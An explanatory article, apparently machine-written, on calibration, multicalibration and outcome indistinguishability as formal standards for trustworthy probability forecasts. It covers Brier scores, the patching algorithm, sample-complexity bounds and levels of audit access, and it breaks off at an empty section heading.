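# Outcome indistinguishability, multicalibration and omniprediction as formal definitions of trustworthy prediction

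## What a predicted probability means and how it can be tested

Outcome indistinguishability, multicalibration and omniprediction are mathematical definitions of trustworthy prediction. Computer scientists introduced them between 2018 and 2022 for programs that assign probabilities to events, such as a patient being alive in five years, a borrower repaying a loan, or a language model's answer being correct. Multicalibration requires the stated probabilities to match observed frequencies within many overlapping groups of cases. Outcome indistinguishability requires that no test in a stated class can distinguish the outcomes a program predicts from those that occur. Omniprediction requires a single set of forecasts to support near-best decisions for many users with different goals. All three arise from an old difficulty in saying what the probability of a single event could mean.

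### The probability of a one-off event

Suppose a hospital's program gives a patient a 70% chance of surviving five years. Five years later the patient is either alive or dead, and nobody can rerun those years to see how often the patient survives. So nobody can compare the forecast with a "true" probability. The same problem arises when a language model reports 70% confidence in an answer, since the answer is either right or wrong. The Harvard computer scientist Cynthia Dwork (2022), in *Fairness, Randomness, and the Crystal Ball*, called the probability of a non-repeatable event "the defining problem of AI", because without an account of it nobody can specify what an ideal prediction algorithm would do.

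People interpret even everyday weather forecasts differently. In *On Individual Risk*, the statistician Philip Dawid (2014) recounts a survey that asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" meant. Some thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Berlin thought that 30 out of every 100 clouds would be black. Meteorologists mean that rain follows in three out of ten cases when conditions are like today's.

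A predicted probability can be read as a frequency among similar cases, which works well when the predictor uses only a few facts about each case. If a program uses only a patient's age and the shape of the tumour, patients fall into a manageable number of types, and a predicted 70% chance of survival means that 70% of patients of that type survive. But *Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) points out that modern programs take in whole genomes or complete browsing histories. Every patient is then the only one of their type, so the survival rate within each type is either 0 or 1.

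In Dawid's example, a life insurer wants to know the risk that a man called Sam will die in the next 12 months. The insurer can find people who match Sam on age, sex, smoking, diet and exercise, and count the deaths among them. But a different list of characteristics gives a different risk, and any list leaves out things the insurer knows about Sam. Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Lengthening the list does not obviously help, because the matching group shrinks until it contains only Sam, and Dawid sees little evidence that the frequency of deaths settles to a stable value before then.

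The choice of class matters in practice. When the actress Angelina Jolie wrote in 2013 about her preventive double mastectomy, she said her doctors had put her risk of breast cancer at 87%. Dawid traces this figure to a group estimate on a genetics company's website, which gave risks of "up to 87%" by age 70 for people with a mutation in either of two genes.

On the rival reading, a process that the literature calls Nature fixes a probability for each patient and then draws the outcome, as if by tossing a coin biased for that patient. The true 70% then exists, but it does not help anyone check a forecast, because each coin is tossed only once. Nobody can even tell from a record of single tosses whether chance was involved, since the record could look the same if Nature had settled every outcome in advance. Guy Rothblum states in *Indistinguishable Predictions and Multi-Group Fair Learning*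 that Nature's true probabilities are unknowable.

Dawid goes further and denies that objective individual risks exist. Höltgen (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument in *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions*, which argues that every probability comes from a prediction method, meaning a choice of what to notice about a situation and a rule for turning it into a number. Even the usual odds at roulette depend on such a choice, because they ignore how the ball and wheel are moving. In the 1960s, Edward Thorp and Claude Shannon built a device that took this motion into account and predicted the results better. The definitions in this field do not depend on whether true probabilities exist, only on the weaker point that nobody ever observes one.

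### Calibration

We can at least observe outcomes. Let a predictor be a function p that gives each case x a number p(x) between 0 and 1, and let the outcome y be 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The predictor is calibrated if, for every value v it uses, the event happens in a fraction v of the cases that receive that value. In symbols, E[y | p(x) = v] = v.

Weather forecasters used this check, sometimes under the name "reliability", before theorists took it up. The classic treatment is Dawid's *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982). The check is to group days by the forecast announced, such as roughly 30%, and find the proportion of days in each group on which it rained. If these proportions are plotted against the forecasts, a calibrated forecaster's points lie on the diagonal. Dawid cited a 1977 study in which experienced weather forecasters did quite well by this standard. He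 also stressed that the check compares forecasts with whether it rained, so it doesn't use the "true" probability of rain on a given day.

The paper's main theorem gives forecasters a reason to accept such a check. It applies to a forecaster whose probabilities obey the laws of probability and who learns each day's weather before forecasting the next. Suppose a critic selects an infinite series of days, choosing each one using only what the forecaster knew the evening before. (Without that restriction, the critic could select only the dry days.) The forecaster must then assign probability 1 to the claim that, over those days, the gap between the average forecast and the proportion of rainy days will shrink to zero. If it does not, something has happened to which the forecaster gave probability 0. Dawid found this result useful but also awkward, because real forecasters are often miscalibrated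 and know it, yet the theory requires them to be certain that they are not.

Calibration is useful to people who act on forecasts. Gopalan and Hu (2025) illustrate this in *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* with the choice of whether to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day is a loss of 0.1, and getting caught in the rain without it is a loss of 0.9. If the chance of rain is q, the average loss is 0.1(1 − q) from carrying it and 0.9q from leaving it at home, so carrying it is better once q passes 0.1. Someone who has only a calibrated forecast can do no better than to treat it as the true chance and apply the same rule. Höltgen notes that if the forecasts over a set of cases add up to the number of events that occur, anyone who cares equally about each event can work out the total gain or loss beforehand. An insurer with 1,000 policies, each with a calibrated 2%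 chance of a claim, can budget for 20 claims without knowing which policyholders will make them.

### The Brier score and the constant forecaster

A second way to grade forecasts is older. In 1950 Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau was worried that scoring rules tempted forecasters to play the system and announce something other than what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a score that would remove the temptation. In the form now usual for yes-or-no events, which is the one in the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*, it is the mean squared difference between forecast and outcome:

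Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (forecast − outcome)²

A lower Brier score is better, and 0 is perfect. Brier's original version added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain", so its scores are twice those of the modern version. In Brier's worked example, ten real forecasts scored 0.19. It rained on three of the ten occasions, and forecasting 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The modern version gives 0.095 and 0.21.

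The score removes the temptation because forecasters get their best expected score by announcing what they really believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that the chance of rain is q but announces p. The expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is smallest at p = q. The standard term for a loss with this property is a proper loss (Gopalan, Stavropoulos and colleagues, 2026, *The Importance of Being Smoothly Calibrated*). Brier made the same point when he wrote that a forecaster "is fooling nobody but himself" if he puts down only zeros and ones without the skill to justify them.

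Calibration and the Brier score can disagree. Here are four invented forecasters over the same ten days, on five of which it rained:

| Forecaster | Forecasts and results | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 50% on all ten days (rain on 5) | Yes | 0.25 |
| Informed | 80% on five days (rain on 4), 20% on five days (rain on 1) | Yes | 0.16 |
| Overconfident | 100% on five days (rain on 4), 0% on five days (rain on 1) | No | 0.20 |
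| Crystal ball | 100% on the five wet days, 0% on the five dry days | Yes | 0.00 |

The constant forecaster uses only the overall frequency of rain, yet is perfectly calibrated. Dawid warned of this in his 1982 paper, and it holds for any base rate. If 3% of patients have a disease, a program that gives every patient a 3% probability passes the calibration check. The overconfident forecaster fails that check but still gets a better Brier score than the constant one, because its forecasts contain real information. Changing every 100% to 80% and every 0% to 20% easily corrects the overconfidence and gives the same forecasts as the informed forecaster. Gopalan and colleagues restate a theorem of Foster and Vohra that makes this exact. A predictor is calibrated if and only if no relabelling of its outputs would lower its expected loss, whichever proper loss is used. Calibration therefore means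 that a predictor gives the right probability for each group of cases it distinguishes, but it may not distinguish between cases at all.

One might conclude that the Brier score is the better standard and drop calibration. The trouble is that nobody can say what counts as a good score. Write p* for Nature's probability. Gopalan and Hu split the expected score into two parts:

E[(y − p)²] = E[(p − p*)²] + E[(y − p*)²]

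The first part is the predictor's error, and the second is any randomness in Nature. The constant forecaster scores 0.25. If each day's rain is a fair coin toss, the forecasts are exactly right and the whole score comes from Nature's randomness. If the weather is deterministic, the whole score comes from the forecaster's error. The score ranks forecasters against each other, but because it is the same in both cases, it does not show how much a forecaster could still improve.

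Dawid's 2014 paper instead checks calibration on more sets of days. Suppose the weather strictly alternates, wet on odd days and dry on even ones. The forecaster who always says 50% passes over all days but fails on the odd days alone, when it rains every time. The crystal ball still passes. A critic can also pick out days using anything the forecaster knew, such as Tuesdays that follow two days of rain. Dawid calls forecasts valid, relative to a body of information, if they rest on that information alone and are calibrated on every set of days that a critic could pick out with it. If two forecasters are valid relative to the same information, their forecasts for each day must get closer and closer as time goes on. Checks on groups of days therefore nearly determine the individual forecasts, even though no one has observed a true probability.

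Requiring forecasts to be valid, meaning that they pass every possible check, does not quite determine the probability for an individual patient. Valid forecasters with the same information agree only in the limit, and changing the forecasts for any finite number of patients would leave them valid. Validity also depends on the information available. Where one valid forecaster says 40%, a better-informed one may say 10% on some of those days and 70% on others, averaging 40%, and both can be valid. The most serious practical problem is that no forecasting method can guarantee validity whatever the weather does. Plain calibration is too weak a替代 requirement, because a forecaster can achieve it without knowing anything about the weather. A useful definition therefore needs a principled way to choose which checks forecasts must pass.

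### Borrowing a standard from cryptography

Cryptographers had faced a similar problem. In *Probabilistic Encryption & How To Play Mental Poker Keeping Secret All Partial Information*, Goldwasser and Micali (1982) wanted an encryption scheme in which an adversary who knows the method and has the encrypted text learns nothing about the message. The public-key systems they had in mind cannot achieve this against an adversary with unlimited time, who could try every key, so the definition considers only adversaries with realistic computing power. Two sources of data are computationally indistinguishable if every efficient program that reads a sample and outputs 0 or 1 outputs 1 almost equally often on both.

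The standard example is a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short string of coin flips into a long string that looks like more of them. Suppose it turns 128 flips into a million binary digits. It can produce at most 2^128 different strings, a tiny fraction of the 2^1,000,000 that real coin flips could produce, so its output is far from random in the strict sense. Someone with unlimited time could detect this by running the generator on every possible input and checking whether a given string appears. But if the generator is good, no program that finishes in a reasonable time can tell its strings from real coin flips noticeably better than by guessing. A bad generator might produce 60% ones. A program that answers "generated" whenever more than 55% of the digits are ones would then give that answer almost always on the generator's strings and almost never on real coin flips.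 On this view, randomness is "subjective to the observer" (Oded Goldreich, *Pseudorandom Generators*, 2012) and not a property of the string itself.

Dwork and colleagues apply the idea to forecasts. If half of all patients were certain to survive, half were certain to die, and no efficient program could tell the two halves apart, a forecast of 50% for everyone would be wrong about every patient. But no observer with realistic computing power would notice if fair coin tosses decided the outcomes instead, and 50% would be the best forecast anyone could feasibly make.

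In the alternating weather example, a very simple test shows that 50% was a poor forecast. The test outputs 1 if the day is odd and wet or even and dry, and 0 otherwise. On the real weather, it always outputs 1. On weather simulated from the forecasts by flipping a fair coin for each day, it outputs 1 half the time. The gap between the two rates, here 1/2, is the test's distinguishing advantage. The patient example differs because no feasible test has more than a negligible advantage there.

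Calibration can be described in the same way. Gopalan and Hu show that a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when the pairs (forecast, real outcome) have the same distribution as the pairs (forecast, outcome drawn from the forecast). A test that uses only those pairs therefore cannot distinguish a perfectly calibrated predictor's real outcomes from simulated ones. The constant forecaster passes such a test because the pairs don't include the date.

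### From privacy to truthfulness

Differential privacy is a precedent for turning a vague good into a formal definition. It guarantees that changing one person's data barely changes the distribution of an algorithm's output, and it measures privacy with a number that engineers can prove bounds on and critics can dispute. Dwork, one of its inventors, also helped develop outcome indistinguishability. The question here is whether trustworthiness can be defined in the same way, first for predictions and then for the reports of AI systems, which increasingly include probabilities or could be made to.

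A report can be called trustworthy because it is truthful, meaning it agrees with the world, or because it is honest, meaning it agrees with what the speaker believes. A forecaster who trusts a broken barometer is honest but often untruthful. If a forecaster expects rain but announces sunshine, and the day turns out sunny, the report is truthful but dishonest. The Brier score gives a forecaster who wants a good score a reason to state a real belief. The tests, however, only compare statements with outcomes, so they can directly certify only a form of truthfulness, over many statements at once and only where the outcomes eventually become known.

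## Multicalibration: correct frequencies within every group

No forecaster can be sure of passing every check a critic might devise, while plain calibration is so weak that a constant forecast can satisfy it. *Multicalibration* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proposed a standard between these extremes. It requires a predictor to be calibrated within every group in a collection fixed in advance. A group can be any set of cases that a program can pick out from the available information, such as patients over 60, patients over 60 at one clinic, or patients in one leaf of a small decision tree. Groups may overlap, and the collection may be far too large to list.

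The original motive for multicalibration was fairness, since a risk score can be right on average for a whole population but too high for one part of it and too low for another. The definition does not require the groups to consist of people.

### One score for two topics

Suppose a language model answers 200 questions and gives every answer a confidence score of 0.7. Half of the questions ask for capital cities, and the model gets 90 of those 100 right. The other half ask for academic citations, and it gets 50 of those right. Overall, 140 of the 200 answers (70%) are right, so the scores are calibrated. But the scores are 0.2 too low for capital cities and 0.2 too high for citations, and these errors cancel in the total. A user who asks only for citations therefore gets overconfident scores.

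Changing the scores to 0.9 for capitals and 0.5 for citations corrects the predictions on both topics and improves the Brier score. With 0.7 everywhere, the Brier score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. After the change, it is 0.09 on capitals and 0.25 on citations, an average of 0.17. The improvement of 0.04 is the square of the 0.2 error on each topic. We use this relationship below to prove that the correction algorithm stops.

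### The definition and a weaker version

A predictor p is perfectly multicalibrated for a collection of groups if, for every group g in the collection and every score v that p uses,

E[y | p(x) = v and x is in g] = v

Multiaccuracy asks only for the right average in each group:

E[y | x is in g] = E[p(x) | x is in g]

Multicalibration implies multiaccuracy, because scores that are right at every level are also right on average, but multiaccuracy does not imply multicalibration. Suppose 50 of the capitals questions are in French and 50 are in English, and the model gets 40 of the French ones and all 50 of the English ones right. A predictor that gives 1.0 to the French answers and 0.8 to the English ones has an average score of 0.9 on capitals, which matches the fraction of answers that are right. If capitals are the only group, the predictor is multiaccurate. It is not multicalibrated, because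 only 80% of the answers it scores at 1.0 are right.

*Agnostic Learning by Imitating* (Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues, 2026) gives a more extreme example. Each case is a long row of fair coin flips, and the outcome to predict is the last flip. The checks can use the number of heads in the row but not their positions. A predictor that predicts with certainty that the last flip will match the first is perfectly multiaccurate, because swapping the two flips doesn't change the number of heads. Yet it is right only half the time, no better than guessing. Even ordinary calibration rules it out, because half of the cases where it predicts heads with certainty come up tails.

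### Why the size of a group has to count

No predictor learned from data satisfies these equations exactly, so the definition needs a tolerance. Requiring every gap, in every group and at every score, to be at most ε is too strict, because a learner cannot guarantee this for rare groups or rare scores. A sample of 1,000 cases will usually contain few or no cases from a group that makes up one case in 10,000. And if only one answer in a group gets a score of 0.37, the frequency there is either 0 or 1, so it cannot be close to 0.37.

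Hébert-Johnson and colleagues deal with this by assuming that every group makes up at least a share γ of all cases, and by letting the predictor be wrong on a small fraction of each group. Later papers mostly weight the gaps instead. In *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026), Collina and colleagues define the error of a predictor as

max over groups g of Σ_v Pr[x is in g and p(x) = v] × |E[y | x is in g and p(x) = v] − v|

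Each group's error is the sum, over all scores, of the gap at that score multiplied by the share of all cases that are in the group and receive that score. The overall error is the largest of these sums. Capitals make up half of all cases, and scoring every answer 0.7 gives them a gap of 0.2, so the overall error is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

Because each group's error is weighted by its share of the cases, a group with 1% of the cases can contribute at most 0.01, however bad its scores are. A guarantee that the weighted error is at most 0.05 therefore doesn't limit the error within that group. Guaranteeing that its scores are right to within 0.05 requires a weighted error of at most 0.0005.

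### What overlap does to corrections

Capitals and citations do not overlap, so one correction for each topic finishes the job. Now add a third group, the questions asked in French, which make up half of each topic:

| | French | English |
|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 40 of 50 right | 50 of 50 right |
| Citations | 20 of 50 right | 30 of 50 right |

After the topic corrections, answers about capitals are at 0.9 and answers about citations are at 0.5, and both topics pass. The French group fails because only 80% of its answers at 0.9 and 40% of its answers at 0.5 are correct. Lowering the French capitals to 0.8 corrects the first error but makes the capitals topic fail, because the only answers still at 0.9 are the 50 English ones, all of which are correct. Raising those to 1.0 fixes this. Correcting the citations in the same way gives 0.4 for French and 0.6 for English. These four corrections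 reduce the Brier score from 0.17 to 0.16.

With three groups, one could instead set a separate score for each of the four boxes in the table. But k overlapping groups can divide the cases into as many as 2^k boxes. For 30 groups, that is over a billion boxes, and nearly all of them would be empty in any real dataset. It is better to correct scores only where there is visible bias, and to keep checking.

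### The patching algorithm

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues turned this into a general procedure, which can start from any existing predictor:

1. Round every score to a grid, such as multiples of 0.1, so that each score level holds enough cases to measure a frequency.
2. For every group and every score level, compare the score with the fraction of those cases in which the event happened.
3. If no gap is large enough to matter, stop.
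4. Otherwise, take the group and level with the largest bias, move those scores to the observed frequency, round them, and return to step 2.

The result is the original predictor plus an ordered list of patches. A new case starts with its original score and goes through the list. If the case belongs to a patch's group and its current score is at that patch's level, the patch changes the score.

It is not obvious that the procedure ever ends. A patch can spoil a group that an earlier patch had fixed, as the French correction did to capitals, and one can imagine the corrections going round in circles. The Brier score shows that they cannot. Take the cases that are about to move. Let w be their share of all cases, v their current score, and v + b the true frequency among them. By the same algebra that makes the Brier score a proper loss, their average squared error splits into two parts:

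E[(y − v)²] = E[(y − (v + b))²] + b²

Moving the score from v to v + b removes the b² and doesn't change the other cases, so the overall Brier score falls by w × b². Correcting the capitals from 0.7 to 0.9 affected half of the cases and lowered the Brier score by 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.02. Correcting the citations lowered it by another 0.02, and each of the four later patches lowered it by 0.25 × 0.1² = 0.0025.

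The Brier score starts at 1 or less and cannot fall below 0. If every patch lowers it by at least some fixed amount δ, there can be at most 1/δ patches, whatever the order and however the groups overlap. (Rounding gives a little back. On a grid with spacing λ it costs at most λ²/4 on the cases that moved, which is no more than a quarter of the gain if b is at least λ.)

To bound the number of patches, suppose the algorithm patches only where the gap exceeds α and the affected cases make up at least a fraction αλ of their group. There are about 1/λ score levels, so the levels too small to patch together hold at most about a fraction α of the group, which the original definition allows the predictor to get wrong. Every group contains at least a fraction γ of all cases, so each patch affects at least a fraction αλγ of all cases and lowers the Brier score by about α³λγ or more. The number of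 patches is therefore at most of the order of 1/(α³λγ), regardless of the number of groups. With all three parameters at 0.1, this comes to 100,000. Real runs should need far fewer, since the bound assumes that each patch lowers the Brier score by the minimum amount and that the score could fall all the way to zero. In the example, the score could fall by only 0.05, which took six patches.

So in principle multicalibration does not reduce accuracy, since every patch is an improvement. With limited data, however, the frequencies in step 2 are only estimates, and a long run of patches starts to fit noise. Ye and Li (2026), in *Multicalibration Boosting*, find a trade-off between group calibration and overall error, and use held-out data and early stopping to control it. They also show that training a more accurate model is not a substitute for patching. In their simulations, random forests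 often had a lower squared error than linear regression but could still have a larger bias within groups. Fitting a linear regression by least squares forces its errors on the training data to average zero within any group that has its own indicator among the inputs, however well the model predicts overall. This is multiaccuracy for those groups. When Ye and Li removed the group indicators from the inputs, the linear model's group biases grew.

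Rounding is a weak point of the algorithm in practice. If the grid is too coarse, the scores lose information, and if it is too fine, some levels hold too few cases to give a reliable frequency. Because the algorithm rounds the scores in every iteration, the effects of a bad grid can compound. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (Globus-Harris and Livni Navon, 2026) analyses a method that avoids most of this problem by rounding only once, at the end. Each iteration trains a new model that receives the previous model's score as an extra input. If the new model can add any multiple of a group's indicator to the old score, the result is multiaccurate. If it can also confine that change to a range of scores, the result is multicalibrated after the final rounding. The data requirement remains, because the more flexible models themselves need more data.

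### Finding a group that fails

Going through every group in step 2 is easy with 20 groups but infeasible for many collections of interest. Suppose each case has 100 yes-or-no attributes and a group is defined by any combination of them, such as French, about history, and not about Europe. Each attribute can be required, excluded or ignored, so there are 3^100 groups, or about 5 × 10^47.

The algorithm does not have to check every group if it can search for one that needs correcting. It subtracts the score from the outcome in every case and looks for a group in which these differences average well above or well below zero. This is a learning problem, called weak agnostic learning, in which the differences are the labels and the group is the rule to learn. "Agnostic" means that nobody assumes any rule in the class fits the data well, and "weak" means that the learner only has to do somewhat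 better than chance whenever some rule in the class does appreciably better than chance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues showed that a weak agnostic learner for a class of groups is enough to run the patching algorithm, and that a method that achieves multicalibration for the class can be turned into such a learner. Multicalibration for a class is therefore as hard as weak agnostic learning for that class, and many simple classes seem to have no efficient algorithm for weak agnostic learning in the worst case.

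Casacuberta and colleagues proved that multiaccuracy is not much easier to achieve, even though the coin-flip predictor shows that a predictor can be multiaccurate without being useful. It was already known that about 1/ε² calls to an agnostic learner produce a multiaccurate predictor. They showed that about 1/ε⁵ calls to any method for multiaccuracy produce an agnostic learner. A single multiaccurate predictor would not be enough, so their procedure builds a series of them, each multiaccurate at every score level of the running average of the earlier ones, and then averages them all. The averaging preserves what the predictors have in common and cancels the noise. As a result, lower bounds for agnostic learning by algorithms that use data only through averages also apply to multiaccuracy.

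In practice, people run an ordinary learner, such as ridge regression or small decision trees, on the differences between outcomes and predictions, and correct the errors it finds. This is reasonable, but when the learner finds no more errors, the predictor is guaranteed to be multicalibrated only for the groups that this learner could find, and a better learner might find more.

*The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle* (Okoroafor, 2026) shows that auditing a finished predictor can be computationally harder than learning a new one. For some classes, estimating a given predictor's multicalibration error to within a small constant factor is NP-hard, even for an auditor with a very fast subroutine that always finds the best-fitting rule in the class (empirical risk minimisation, or ERM). The same subroutine is enough to learn a new multicalibrated predictor efficiently.

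The difficulty comes from the absolute values in the definition. Within one group, scores may be too high at some levels and too low at others, and the error adds up the sizes of all the gaps. The subroutine can find the worst group once the auditor has guessed the direction of the gap at each level, but with m levels there are 2^m possible guesses. Ten score levels require only 1,024 searches, so the number becomes a problem only for fine grids. A stricter notion called swap multicalibration avoids this problem by allowing a different worst group at each score level, so the auditor can search each level separately, with two searches per level. The swap error is never smaller than the ordinary error, so a predictor that passes the stricter check also passes the ordinary one. A predictor that fails the stricter check may still pass the ordinary one, since the swap error can be larger by a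 factor as big as the number of levels.

### How much data it takes

For plain calibration, about 1/ε² cases with known outcomes are enough, because a forecaster can estimate the overall frequency and predict it every time. For multicalibration, the 2018 algorithm's guarantee requires about 1/ε⁷ cases under the weighted error above. Later methods reduced this number, and Collina and colleagues settled the question in 2026 by proving that about 1/ε³ cases are sufficient and, in the worst case, necessary. All these rates leave out constants and logarithmic factors. At ε = 0.05, 1/ε⁷ is 1.28 billion cases and 1/ε³ is 8,000.

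Collina and colleagues show where the extra factor of 1/ε over plain calibration comes from. They construct a problem with about 1/ε types of case, each with a slightly different frequency, and a modest collection of groups that jointly prevent the predictor from lumping types together. The predictor has to learn each frequency to within about ε, which takes about 1/ε² cases per type, or 1/ε³ in total. If the number of groups, k, stays fixed while ε shrinks, this construction no longer works, and the rate returns to 1/ε², multiplied by a factor of up to 2^k.

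At first only randomised predictors reached the 1/ε³ rate. They draw a score at random for each query, so two identical patients can get different scores, which is undesirable in a predictor meant to be trustworthy. Drawing the random numbers once and reusing them prevents this but can break calibration. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (Noarov and Roth, 2026) gives an example, adapted here. Suppose users ask a model only two questions, equally often, and it always gets question A wrong and question B right. A randomised predictor of whether the model's answer is right gives A a score of 1/3 two-thirds of the time and 2/3 otherwise, and gives B a score of 2/3 two-thirds of the time and 1/3 otherwise. This predictor is calibrated, because a third of the answers scored 1/3 are right, as are two-thirds of those scored 2/3. If each question is instead permanently assigned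 one of the two scores, the calibration error is at least 1/6, whichever scores are drawn.

Only cases that recur often cause trouble. Noarov and Roth use the training data to put a range around the true frequency of each recurring case, and they allow only scores in or near that range. The range narrows as the case appears more often. In the example, A's score would soon stay near 0 and B's near 1. Fixing the random numbers then does little harm, and the predictor always gives the same case the same score. The method needs about 1/ε³ + log(number of groups)/ε² cases, while the best earlier method without randomness needed about 1/ε⁶.

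For someone who wants many groups, the logarithm is good news, provided that a computer can go through the groups one by one. If it can only search them with a learner, the price is higher. Okoroafor's algorithm needs about d/ε³ cases, where d is the VC dimension of the class, a standard measure of how flexible its rules are. With unlimited computation, 1/ε³ + d/ε² would do. The gap is real, because Okoroafor also proves that no method restricted to a reasonable number of such searches can do better once d is at least about 1/ε. With ε = 0.05, the formulas give these rough figures:

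| What the predictor must satisfy | Rate | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration only | 1/ε² | 400 |
| 1,000 listed groups | 1/ε³ + log(groups)/ε² | 10,800 |
| 1,000,000 listed groups | 1/ε³ + log(groups)/ε² | 13,500 |
| Groups with d = 100, unlimited computation | 1/ε³ + d/ε² | 48,000 |
| Groups with d = 100, search by a learner | d/ε³ | 800,000 |

The absolute numbers are not very reliable because the constants are missing, but the comparisons are informative. Going from a thousand groups to a million increases the data needed by about a quarter. Halving the error ε multiplies the 1/ε³ term by eight.

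Having small groups increases the amount of data needed much more than having many groups does. For a group with 1% of the cases, being right to within 0.05 means an overall error ε of 0.0005, which makes 1/ε³ 8 billion. That overstates the problem, since one could apply the method to the group on its own with about 8,000 cases from it. But getting those cases means collecting some 800,000 in all, or finding a way to sample the group directly.

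A predictor also needs more cases when it has to report more than one linked quantity, such as the expected length of a hospital stay, its variance and its skewness. *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (Lu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2026) proves that reporting k such quantities takes about 1/ε^(k+2) cases when k is at least 2. For three quantities at ε = 0.05, this is 3.2 million cases. Adding more groups again requires few extra cases, at log(number of groups)/ε².

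### Forecasting one case at a time

All of this assumes that the cases are independent draws from one fixed source. That assumption may not hold for weather forecasts or for a system whose users change their habits. In the online version of the problem, the forecaster announces each score before seeing the outcome, and the guarantee must hold for any sequence of outcomes, even one that an adversary picks. The smallest total multicalibration error that a forecaster can guarantee over T rounds grows as T^(2/3).

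This rate comes from balancing two sources of error, rounding and chance. If a forecaster knows each round's true probability but reports the nearest of m levels, rounding adds an error of up to 1/m per round, or T/m over T rounds. Each level comes up about T/m times, so by chance the number of events at that level differs from its expected value by about √(T/m). Over m levels, these differences add up to about √(mT). The two errors are equal when m is T^(1/3). With a million rounds, this means 100 levels and an error of about 10,000 from each source, or roughly 0.02 per round in total.

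For plain calibration, a forecaster can do slightly better than this by shading the forecasts a little so that the errors cancel over time. The best achievable rate is still unknown, but it lies between T^0.544 and something just below T^(2/3). *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026), also by Collina and colleagues, shows that three groups are enough to make shading ineffective for multicalibration if membership may depend on the forecast. One group contains the rounds where the forecast is well above the true probability, another those where it is well below, and the third all the rest. Shaded forecasts fall into the first two groups, where their errors no longer cancel, and a forecaster who stays close to the true probability still incurs the full error from luck. If groups may depend only on the case and not on the forecast, a fixed number of them is not enough to force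 the T^(2/3) rate, but a number that grows like the cube of log T is. At that rate, an average error of ε takes about 1/ε³ rounds, so multicalibration against an adversary needs about as much data as multicalibration with independent cases.

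## Outcome indistinguishability: predictions that no allowed test can refute

Multicalibration checks a predictor against a list of groups, while outcome indistinguishability (OI) checks it against a list of tests. Each test is a program that takes a case and an outcome and classifies the outcome as real or generated by the predictor. OI is equivalent to multicalibration for simple tests, but not for tests that can run the predictor, which can require an extremely large amount of computation to pass.

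### The definition

Fix a predictor p, a class of tests and a tolerance ε. The predictor is outcome indistinguishable for that class if every test A in it satisfies

|Pr[A(x, y; p) = 1] − Pr[A(x, ỹ; p) = 1]| ≤ ε

Both probabilities use cases x from the same real population. On the left, y is the actual outcome. On the right, ỹ is a simulated outcome that equals 1 with probability p(x). The p after the semicolon stands for the test's access to the predictor, which can range from none to its full source code. The difference between the two probabilities is the test's distinguishing advantage. A test counts against the predictor only if it outputs 1 at different rates for real and simulated outcomes, so an output of 1 is by itself neither a pass nor a fail.

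A short calculation shows what a test can detect. For a given case, let δ(x) = A(x, 1) − A(x, 0). This is 1 if the test outputs 1 only when the event happens, −1 if it does so only when the event does not happen, and 0 if the outcome makes no difference. With p* for Nature's probability, the test outputs 1 on the real outcome with probability p*(x)A(x, 1) + (1 − p*(x))A(x, 0). For the simulated outcome, p replaces p*. Subtracting and averaging over cases gives

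advantage = |E[(p*(x) − p(x)) × δ(x)]|

So a test refutes a predictor when the predictor's errors correlate with δ. We can run the test without knowing p*, because we get the two rates by counting.

The formula also shows why a forecast of 1/2 for everyone passes when half of the patients are certain to survive but no efficient program can pick them out. Suppose some efficient test had an advantage of 0.1 against that forecast. Anyone could then compute δ for a patient by running the test twice. They would guess "survivor" if δ is 1 and "non-survivor" if it is −1, and toss a coin if it is 0. If the difference inside the absolute value is negative, they would swap the two guesses. By the formula, these guesses would be right with probability 1/2 + 0.1. But we assumed that no efficient program can do noticeably better than 1/2, so no such test exists.

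The limit on computing power is necessary. If S is the exact set of survivors, the test "the patient is in S and survived" outputs 1 on half of the real cases and a quarter of the simulated ones, so it distinguishes the two. If the class contained such a test for every possible set of patients, p could pass them all only by being close to p* almost everywhere. Dwork and colleagues therefore restrict the class to tests that someone could feasibly run.

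### Four levels of access

Dwork and colleagues illustrate the levels of access with a medical board that audits a program that predicts five-year survival. The board receives patients' files with outcomes that are either real or simulated from the program's predictions. The program passes if the board cannot tell which.

At the lowest level, no-access OI, the board sees only files and outcomes, and a very bad program can pass the audit. Suppose every patient has a true chance of 1/2, and the program predicts 0 or 1 roughly at random. Its predictions still average about 1/2 in any sizeable group that the board can describe, as they did for the predictor that guessed the last coin flip from the first.

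At the next level, sample-access OI, the board also sees the prediction for each patient, and this program fails. A test that outputs 1 when the outcome equals the prediction outputs 1 on every simulated file but on only half of the real ones.

Oracle-access OI lets the board query the program on any patient, including patients who are not in the sample. Suppose half of the files belong to adults and half to children, each child's file contains a parent's file, and the child always has the same outcome as that parent. Adults' outcomes follow a rule too complicated for the board to compute. The program correctly predicts 0 or 1 for every adult but gives every child 50%. A board that sees only files and predictions finds nothing wrong, since the adults' predictions are exact and the children's outcomes look like coin tosses. With queries, the board can enter the parent's file and check whether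 the child's outcome matches the program's answer. Real outcomes always match, and simulated ones match half the time. Since children make up half of the files, the advantage is 1/4.

At the top level, code-access OI, the board can read the program's code. It can then run the program on any patient, so it no longer needs queries, and it may also find something by analysing the code.

Queries help only if the board can choose them after seeing the file. Suppose the board examines the program for as long as it likes and writes t bits of notes, but loses access before the files arrive, which cryptographers call a lunchtime attack. Dwork and colleagues turn each of the 2^t possible sets of notes into a separate test that has those notes built in and uses only the file, the outcome and the prediction. A program that passes all of these sample-access tests also passes the board's inspection.

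### Turning groups into tests and tests into groups

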